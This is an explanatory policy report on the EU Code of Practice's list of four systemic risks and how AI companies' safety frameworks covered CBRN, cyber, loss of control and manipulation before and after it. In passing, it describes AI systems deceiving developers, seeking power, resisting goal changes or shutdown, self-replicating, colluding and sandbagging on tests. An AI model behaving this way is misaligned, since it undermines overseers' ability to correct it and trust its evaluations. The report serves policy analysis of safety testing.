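# The EU Code of Practice's list of systemic risks and its effect on AI developers' safety frameworks

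## The Code of Practice and company safety frameworks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that build large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies follow the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A company that signs it and has a highly capable model must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or accidents; cyberattacks; people losing control of a model; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Before the Code, AI companies mostly decided for themselves which dangers to test for and recorded their choices in their own safety frameworks. This section examines whether the official list changed what companies say they test for.

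Some companies listed more risks in their published safety frameworks after July 2025, but a newly listed risk can have a lot of testing behind it or almost none. American state laws on these frameworks also appeared in this period, so it is hard to know how much of the change is due to the Code.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it concerns particular uses of AI. The law bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, and attaches conditions to others, such as software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. General-purpose models don't fit neatly into this scheme because the same model can sort CVs, write code and draft a speech, so the Act has a separate chapter for them. The chapter's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed,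 and puts it on the EU market under its own name. These duties apply whether or not the company is European.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test for which models count as general-purpose AI. Training must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the model must be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models must, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

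Developers of a much smaller group of models have heavier duties because those models carry "systemic risk". The *Article 55* page of the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act quotes the full definition from Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the businesses that build products on a model.

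"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which narrows the definition considerably. A chatbot's bad dietary advice may hurt many people, but a much weaker model could give the same advice, so the harm is arguably not systemic in the legal sense. The rest of the definition is very broad: "society as a whole" could cover almost anything, and the definition lists no specific dangers.

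High-impact capabilities cannot be measured directly, so the law uses the computing power used in training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have them. That is a hundred times the approximate threshold for a general-purpose model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will, and it can argue in the same notification that the model is less capable than presumed. If the Commission disagrees, the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A Commission Q&A lists the number of users and access to tools as examples of what the Commission may consider.

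The presumption may become outdated. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find a quicker way for providers to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold, but the law still set it at 10^25 as of 27 July 2026.

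Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty most relevant to risk lists is in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

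The article does not specify which systemic risks developers must assess. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, this meant that developers could not be sure they were complying and regulators could not be sure that developers were doing enough. A company could in principle have carefully assessed the risk of biological weapons, ignored manipulation, and argued that it had covered the systemic risks that mattered.

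### The Code and what "voluntary" means

The Code was meant to fill in that kind of detail. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they led the drafting over about nine months. Companies, civil society groups and academics took part throughout. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, put the number of participants at nearly 1,000. The chairs took written comments on a third draft until 30 March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The fourth draft became the final one, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40 measures in it.

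According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the measures fall into three separately authored chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter, which corresponds to Article 55 and contains the list of four risks, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks. Before it puts a model on the market, it identifies the risks the model could pose, analyses each one (partly by testing the model) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory has to add safeguards and assess the risks again, restrict the model, or keep it off the market. If it goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a model report explaining why, and it keeps monitoring the model after release.

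Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a systemic-risk model must comply with Article 55, and signing is one way to show that it does. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether those means are good enough. Meta refused to sign, so it still has a legal duty to assess systemic risks but has not committed to using the Code's procedure and list of risks.

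The Commission offers companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, but a signatory could still be in breach of the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that following the Code gives no "presumption of conformity", which Article 55(2) reserves for harmonised standards. The Center for AI Safety wrote that regulators would assume a company following the Code was also following the Act. That is probably a fair guess about how regulators behave, but the Act doesn't require them to assume it.

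The Code also seems to matter for companies that haven't signed it. In December 2026 the lawyer Andreas Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is one practitioner's reading, and Mätzler's firm represents providers. But if he is right, the Code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it, and refusing to sign gives them less freedom than it seems to.

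### Frameworks, risk domains and thresholds

Companies were writing safety frameworks well before the Code required them. A framework states which severe risks a developer assesses, when a model becomes too dangerous to handle as usual, and what the developer will do then. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By the end of 2025 there were twelve such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

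A risk domain is a category of risk that a framework covers, such as cyber offence. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires further safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts, shows how the parts connect. One of its risk domains, biological and chemical weapons, has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it can give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human involvement once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI tests its models to find out how close they are to each threshold. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards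 have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A risk domain without a capability threshold is little more than a topic the company has said it will think about, which is one reason why the number of domains a company lists is a limited measure of its framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

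Differing labels also make it hard to judge which risks a framework covers. In METR's December 2025 comparison, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a domain called loss of control. OpenAI had "AI Self-improvement" and Anthropic had autonomous AI research and development, both of which concern models that speed up the building of better models. That ability is one way people could lose control of AI, so the two companies arguably covered part of the risk already, though a stricter reader would want tests of whether a model resists correction or evades oversight.

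The Code's framework requirements borrow heavily from this industry practice and add obligations to it. A signatory has to justify how it decides that a risk is acceptable, say who in the company is responsible, and estimate when its models will pass the next level of risk. It has to review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and log what it changed and why. It also has to send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The version on a company's website may be abridged, because the safety chapter requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies can also remove sensitive commercial details.

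### The Seoul commitments

Most of these frameworks exist because of a promise that predates the Code. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The others promised to publish theirs before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

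The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required companies to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. Companies also had to describe what they would do when a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

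The commitments required a framework to be "focused on severe risks" but did not list those risks. Companies were to choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Many people saw this as a strength at the time. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner, also welcomed them, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

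The companies' frameworks covered different risks, according to METR's December 2025 comparison. The Emirati company G42 covered only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Google DeepMind covered five domains, including harmful manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Cohere covered malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but mostly different in kind from the catastrophes the other companies addressed. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common subjects, while only some frameworks covered persuasion.

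Ten of the twelve frameworks METR lists come from the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index names Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had yet to publish one. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

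### The timetable

The AI Act does come with penalties, but they arrived in stages. Three dates matter for the models:

- **2 August 2025.** The duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55, began to apply to newly released models.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including through fines.
- **2 August 2027.** Providers must have brought models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

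The Code appeared only about three weeks before the first of these dates, which left companies little time to rewrite their frameworks. The Commission allowed for this by having the AI Office spend the first year treating signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and working with them towards full compliance. So the legal pressure on frameworks from late 2025 was real but light. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate a provider or order it to change course until August 2026.

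In 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. It left the rules for general-purpose models on their original schedule, according to the National Law Review.

The safety frameworks from early 2025 were due under the Seoul commitments, months before the final Code. They are therefore the best available record of which risks companies chose when no regulator had given them a list. The Code may still have influenced them, because it was already being drafted and companies were commenting on it.

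The 2027 date also lets a company whose most capable models all came out before August 2025 leave them unchanged until August 2027. Article 55 applies to the company sooner only if it releases a new one.

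## The risks four companies covered before the Code

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI each published a safety framework in February 2025, around the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. All four covered cyberattacks and at least some CBRN weapons. Only xAI had a domain called loss of control, and none had one for manipulation.

### What each company listed

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) named three capabilities for the company to track. Two concern misuse, namely significant help with building a CBRN weapon and with planning highly disruptive cyberattacks. The third, "advanced autonomy", is a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research and development (AI R&D).

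Microsoft rates each capability low, medium, high or critical, and a high or critical rating means more review and safeguards before release. For autonomy, the rating mostly depends on how much work a model can do unaided. A model is rated low if it can only manage basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person less than an hour. It is rated high if it can do several days' worth of general work and recover from complicated errors, and critical if it can fully automate AI R&D at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

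Microsoft tests a model for dangerous capabilities only if the model performs at the frontier on benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It runs these benchmarks on models it expects to reach that level and on any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the amount of computing at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI R&D, with a single threshold for each. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if its guidance would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, beyond what public research and tools already allow. It crosses the AI R&D threshold only if it replaces human researchers and fully automates the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. Read literally, this excludes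 a model that does 90% of that work.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) started from outcomes instead of capabilities. It listed six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. These included an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network and the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta's top threshold applies when a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to one of these outcomes, meaning the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development.

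xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February and covered two categories, "malicious use" and loss of control. Malicious use included CBRN weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with a focus on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For loss of control, xAI proposed testing whether a model lies under pressure, whether it values gaining power and whether it protects its own values from change. A second draft from xAI, dated 20 February, kept both categories.

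xAI's list of risks came closest to the Code's, but its draft was the least finished of the four frameworks and committed xAI to the least. The company wrote most of its thresholds as "X%" followed by an example. Under one example, a model that lied in just under half of the cases on MASK, an honesty benchmark, would pass. xAI said its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed", and the document applied only to future models "not currently in development".

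### Why the companies chose these risks

Microsoft picked capabilities that it thought could emerge in the "short-to-medium term" and threaten national security or public safety at scale. It left "longer-term or more speculative capabilities", which it did not name, to research, and left risks that depend heavily on how people use a model and on local laws and norms to its general AI governance programme. Manipulation arguably belongs in the last group, since rules on political campaigning, for example, differ between countries, but Microsoft did not say where it had put it. Microsoft described the risks on its list as "connected to high-impact model capabilities", which is close to the AI Act's wording on systemic risk, so it may already have had the EU in mind.

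Amazon limited its framework to severe risks that are unique to frontier models and need specialised tests and safeguards. It left other risks to its wider responsible-AI programme. The framework included automated AI R&D because this could speed up the development of models with more dangerous CBRN or cyber capabilities, or "other severe risks". Amazon's concern here was mainly that misuse could get worse faster, and it did not mention people losing control of the models.

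Meta gave the most explicit reasons. An outcome had to meet four criteria:

1. It is plausible: Meta can trace how it would come about and define at least one scenario that testers can simulate.
2. It is catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
3. It is "net new": existing tools do not allow it at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost.
4. It is instantaneous or irremediable, so the harm either arrives at once or becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

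Meta wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes and avoid "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". This is reasonable for a company with limited testing staff, but the criteria make it hard for slow harms to qualify. For example, a model that gradually shifted the political opinions of millions of people could do enormous damage that was neither sudden nor clearly irreversible.

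Loss of control poses a different problem for Meta's method. Meta's threat scenarios describe how "threat actors", such as criminals or states, might use a model to cause a catastrophe, but no such actor is involved when a model escapes its developers' control by itself. Meta would therefore tend to miss this risk, however bad the outcome.

Meta applied its criteria with some flexibility. One of its cyber outcomes is widespread economic damage from long-running scams, which criminals already run and which do their damage over time. Meta presumably counted this outcome as net new because a model could run the scams for much less than they cost on the black market. By the same logic, mass propaganda at a fraction of today's cost could also have counted as net new.

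xAI explained its choices only briefly. It wrote that advanced models could make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that some AI systems might develop values at odds with humanity's interests. It gave no criteria for leaving other risks out.

None of the companies presented its list as final. Microsoft promised to discuss improvements every six months, Amazon to revisit its framework at least once a year, and xAI to publish an update within three months. Meta planned periodic exercises with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes. Some of the lists might therefore have grown even without the Code.

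There is some reason to doubt that these reviews would have found much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. But manipulation and loss of control were already well known by 2025, so a company could add them without discovering any new risks.

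### How the lists compare with the Code's

Comparing the February lists with the four risks in the final Code takes some judgement, because the companies defined their categories differently. In the table, "yes" means a company named the risk, or something very close to it, as a domain. "Partly" means it covered only some of the risk, or only one way it could arise. The entries do not measure how well a company tested for these risks.

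| Company | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Partly (advanced autonomy) | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Partly (automated AI R&D) | No |
| Meta | Partly (chemical and biological only) | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes (in draft) | No |

The entries for autonomy and AI R&D are the most debatable. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible causes. On that wording, Microsoft and Amazon were already watching for one of these causes.

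However, the Code lists autonomy and the automation of AI R&D separately, as capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk rather than as systemic risks themselves. A highly autonomous model might still follow instructions exactly, and a less capable one might resist being shut down. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon set a threshold for such resistance, so "partly" seems the fairest entry for them. Meta gets a "no" because it treated automated AI R&D only as something that could strengthen a model's other capabilities, and named no catastrophic outcome for it.

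Whether automated AI R&D counts as loss of control affects how much the companies appear to have changed later. If it does, Microsoft and Amazon had only manipulation left to add of the four risks after the Code came out, and if not, they had both manipulation and loss of control to add.

Of the four kinds of CBRN weapon, Meta's framework left out radiological and nuclear. The gap between Meta and the others may be smaller than it appears in the table, because a company can name all four kinds and test for fewer. For example, the malicious-use benchmarks for which xAI proposed thresholds were all about biology, except for two on cybersecurity.

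Testing for nuclear risks is also difficult in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (updated April 2025) explains that the expertise needed to make a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It adds that anyone trying to build a bomb would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply.

Of the four companies, Meta came closest to covering manipulation, with its scam outcome. Its example was "pig butchering", in which a fraudster builds up a victim's trust before taking their money. A model that automated this would be deceiving people, possibly a great many of them. But Meta filed the outcome under cybersecurity, and it proposed to look for the ability to use web tools and carry out long plans, not for persuasiveness. The Code's definition of manipulation is also broader than theft,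 since it concerns the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A generous reader could still argue that Meta partly covered the risk.

### Manipulation in other companies' frameworks

Leaving out manipulation was common at the time. In March 2025, METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies, including these four, and found that only OpenAI and NVIDIA listed persuasion or manipulation. Eleven of the twelve covered biological weapons in some form, eight covered cyberattacks as a separate domain, and six covered automated AI R&D.

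Only xAI and the South Korean company Naver used the term "loss of control", but other companies covered related risks. Google DeepMind covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. OpenAI and the coding company Magic covered models that can copy themselves and keep themselves running.

The count of two companies slightly overstates how well manipulation was covered. NVIDIA made its risk categories depend on a model's capabilities and intended use, and METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework. OpenAI was therefore the only one of the twelve companies that both listed persuasion and had thresholds, and it dropped the category a few weeks later.

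### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The earlier "beta" version of OpenAI's framework tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced these with biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new group of "research categories", which it would study further before deciding whether to track them. Persuasion was in neither group.

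OpenAI said in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document setting out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

The decision followed from new criteria. OpenAI would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant that thousands of people could die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI acknowledged that the criteria were partly informed by Meta's framework, and apart from "measurable" they are almost the same as Meta's.

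OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not explain why manipulation could not cause harm on that scale, or say whether persuasion failed any of the other criteria.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for Fortune, that outside experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children or those living in authoritarian states. A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked to stay anonymous, found the change reasonable, saying that persuasion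 is a vaguer category than weapons or cyberattacks and is difficult to evaluate before a model's release.

Researchers can measure whether a model changes people's minds. A team from Cornell and MIT, which Goldman and Kahn mention, found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. It is much harder to estimate the deaths or economic damage that a change of opinion might cause, and in that experiment the persuasion probably did people good. This difficulty is a serious argument for dropping the category, but not a decisive one, because usage rules and misuse investigations mostly work after a model is public. When OpenAI dropped the category, it gave up its commitment to assess the risk before release.

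*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected to OpenAI dropping persuasion. It argued that covering persuasion had been one of the best things about the old framework and that other companies should have added it to theirs. Of the companies METR had counted in March as covering persuasion, only NVIDIA still did.

The EU appeared to be moving in the same direction that spring. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament worried that the latest draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. But the final Code's list included manipulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that several developers had added sections on it to their frameworks during 2025.

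## How the list of four risks was drafted and what it requires

The experts who drafted the Code kept four risks on their list from the first draft to the final version: manipulation, CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. They also listed discrimination and automated AI R&D at first, but did not keep either as a separate risk.

### From six risks to four

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It named six systemic risks, of which the law firm DLA Piper lists cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI R&D and manipulation. The sixth was large-scale discrimination. Manipulation was a loose category at this point. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq includes disinformation, loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge" in that category, and another law firm, Gilbert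 + Tobin, gives election interference as an example.

The chairs and vice-chairs received 354 submissions on this draft. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), published on 19 December, cut the list to five risks and made automated AI R&D part of one called "loss of human oversight". The drafters explained that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", which is probably why they moved it. Automating research is a capability, and the risk is that people can no longer follow or steer the result.

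Under the first draft's list, the work on automated AI R&D in Microsoft's and Amazon's February 2025 frameworks would have counted as full coverage of a third risk, instead of partial coverage of loss of control.

The drafters also published the considerations behind their choices. They looked at how quickly a harm could spread, whether it could set off other harms, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a few people could cause it. They also applied practical tests: the risk had to be recognised in major international documents, a model's developer had to be able to assess it, and companies or researchers had to have already shown that at least some aspects of it could be assessed.

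So the drafters built the list partly from what companies were already doing. Some overlap between the list and the frameworks of early 2025 is therefore expected, and is weak evidence of the Code's influence on companies.

In a note in the same draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might fit better in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. But the list stayed in the Code, so only signatories have committed to it.

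The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. The chairs and vice-chairs reported another 336 submissions in its opening statement. The European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), described the draft's structure as "more streamlined". The drafters dropped the second draft's performance indicators, including the percentage of a company's identified risks that had an "unacceptable" tier. They also removed discrimination from the compulsory list, leaving four risks.

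A week later the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT pointed out that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights. Recital 110, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. The draft's list of four risks included none of these.

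CDT was right about what the Act covers, but there is a reasonable case for leaving discrimination out. The Act's definition also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but even a fairly weak model can reject job applicants unfairly. The second draft had traced discrimination to models' propensities (their tendencies to behave in certain ways) rather than their capabilities. The risk of discrimination also depends heavily on the product that another company builds with the model, which the model's developer may never see.

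Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, made nearly the opposite complaint. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it called the choice of compulsory risks a "fundamental issue" that would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It considered cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four, and wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the state of the technology years ahead.

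Hugging Face listed harmful manipulation among the risks that the draft required companies to assess. Some members of the European Parliament feared that testing for disinformation and threats to democracy had become voluntary. Since assessing manipulation was still required, they were presumably worried about harms outside that category. The drafters kept manipulation on the list even after OpenAI, one of the largest developers, dropped persuasion from its own framework a few weeks later.

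The final text was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the four risks in its safety chapter. It includes privacy and non-discrimination among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for further risks. CDT therefore got a requirement that signatories consider these harms, but not that they assess them in every model. Hugging Face did not get a shorter list, but small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed model reports and can ask the AI Office for help with some of the testing.

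| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as loss of human oversight | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI R&D | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Not listed separately | A possible cause of loss of control |
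| Discrimination | Listed | Listed | Not listed | An example to consider |

### The final definitions

Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter defines the four "specified systemic risks" as follows:

- CBRN: a model could enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, acquire or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the harm they could do.
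- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intentions or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and a model creating or improving AI by itself.
- Cyber offence: a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. It could do this by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing their impact, for example by automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.
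- Harmful manipulation: a model could enable the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition gives particular attention to conversations of several turns and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

The CBRN and cyber definitions are close to those already in companies' frameworks, since both depend on how much a model helps an attacker. The manipulation definition changed more during the drafting. In December 2024 it covered only large-scale manipulation, but under the final wording a model that helped someone deceive a handful of central bankers could also count.

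The word "strategic" narrows the definition. A model that misleads millions of people through factual errors isn't distorting their beliefs strategically, so such errors probably fall outside harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues list a model's tendency to "hallucinate" or produce misinformation as a possible source of systemic risk in general.

None of the four definitions includes a number of deaths or an amount of money. Each company has to decide how much help to an attacker is "significant" and how large a "large population" is.

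### Looking for risks outside the list

A signatory also has to look for systemic risks that aren't on the list. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types to start from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and threats to privacy and non-human welfare. From these, the signatory compiles a list of risks that its model might pose. It also has to consider past incidents, information about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

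The signatory then narrows the list. Appendix 1.2 repeats the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and adds six characteristics that help make a risk systemic, such as growing with the number of users or causing damage that would be hard to reverse.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk and is not meant to be complete. Fourteen are capabilities, including long-term planning and evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, such as discriminatory bias or colluding with other AI models. The other thirteen concern the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools or the number of people who use it.

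This search gives a company a lot of discretion. The company must consider discrimination in hiring, for example, but it may conclude that the risk isn't systemic because a much weaker model would discriminate just as badly. It has to describe its reasoning to the AI Office, which could disagree. It can't make this kind of argument about manipulation, because a signatory has to treat manipulation as a systemic risk for every model the safety chapter covers.

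### What a company must do about manipulation

A signatory that has never assessed manipulation and wants to release a new chatbot in the EU first has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, a political group might run thousands of accounts that hold long, personalised conversations with undecided voters. In another, a foreign agent might use the model to deceive a minister over several weeks. The safety chapter lets the company choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate".

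The company next gathers evidence from sources other than the model, such as published research on persuasion, records of past influence campaigns and interviews with experts. It also has to test the model, using methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues mention benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, among other methods. They also require open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour.

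A benchmark that scores single persuasive paragraphs would be a weak test of manipulation, because the definition stresses longer conversations. A better test might measure people's opinions before and after they talk to the model and compare the change with the effect of a human campaigner.

The tests also have to show what a determined user could get out of the model. If the political group in the scenario could fine-tune the model (train it further on its own material), the testers must be able to do the same. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods.

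The company normally has to bring in independent evaluators for each risk, so having outsiders test the chatbot for biological weapons risks wouldn't satisfy the requirement for manipulation risks. If it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, it can go ahead without independent evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

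The company can also skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A model released before the Code can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception could be lenient for manipulation, because a company that never tested its older models for it is unlikely to have found such grounds. But the new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, so the exception becomes less useful as a company's models improve.

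The company uses the scenarios and test results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a probability, a word such as "moderate", or a position on a grid of likelihood and impact. OpenAI's criteria of April 2025 measured severe harm in deaths, injuries and economic damage. Manipulation is easier to assess under the Code because companies do not have to convert a change in public opinion into any of these.

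The company then compares its findings with the risk tiers in its framework. Each tier must describe a measurable level of capability, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For manipulation, a company might set a tier at the point where a half-hour conversation with the model changes people's political views more than one with a trained campaigner does. The framework must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier.

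The company decides whether the manipulation risk is acceptable, both on its own and combined with the model's other systemic risks. It must leave a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that may fail. If either the manipulation risk or the combined risk is too high, the company can't proceed until it has fixed the problem and repeated the assessment. It might train the model to refuse requests for targeted propaganda, monitor conversations for signs of an influence campaign, or at first give access only to users it has vetted. These safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them.

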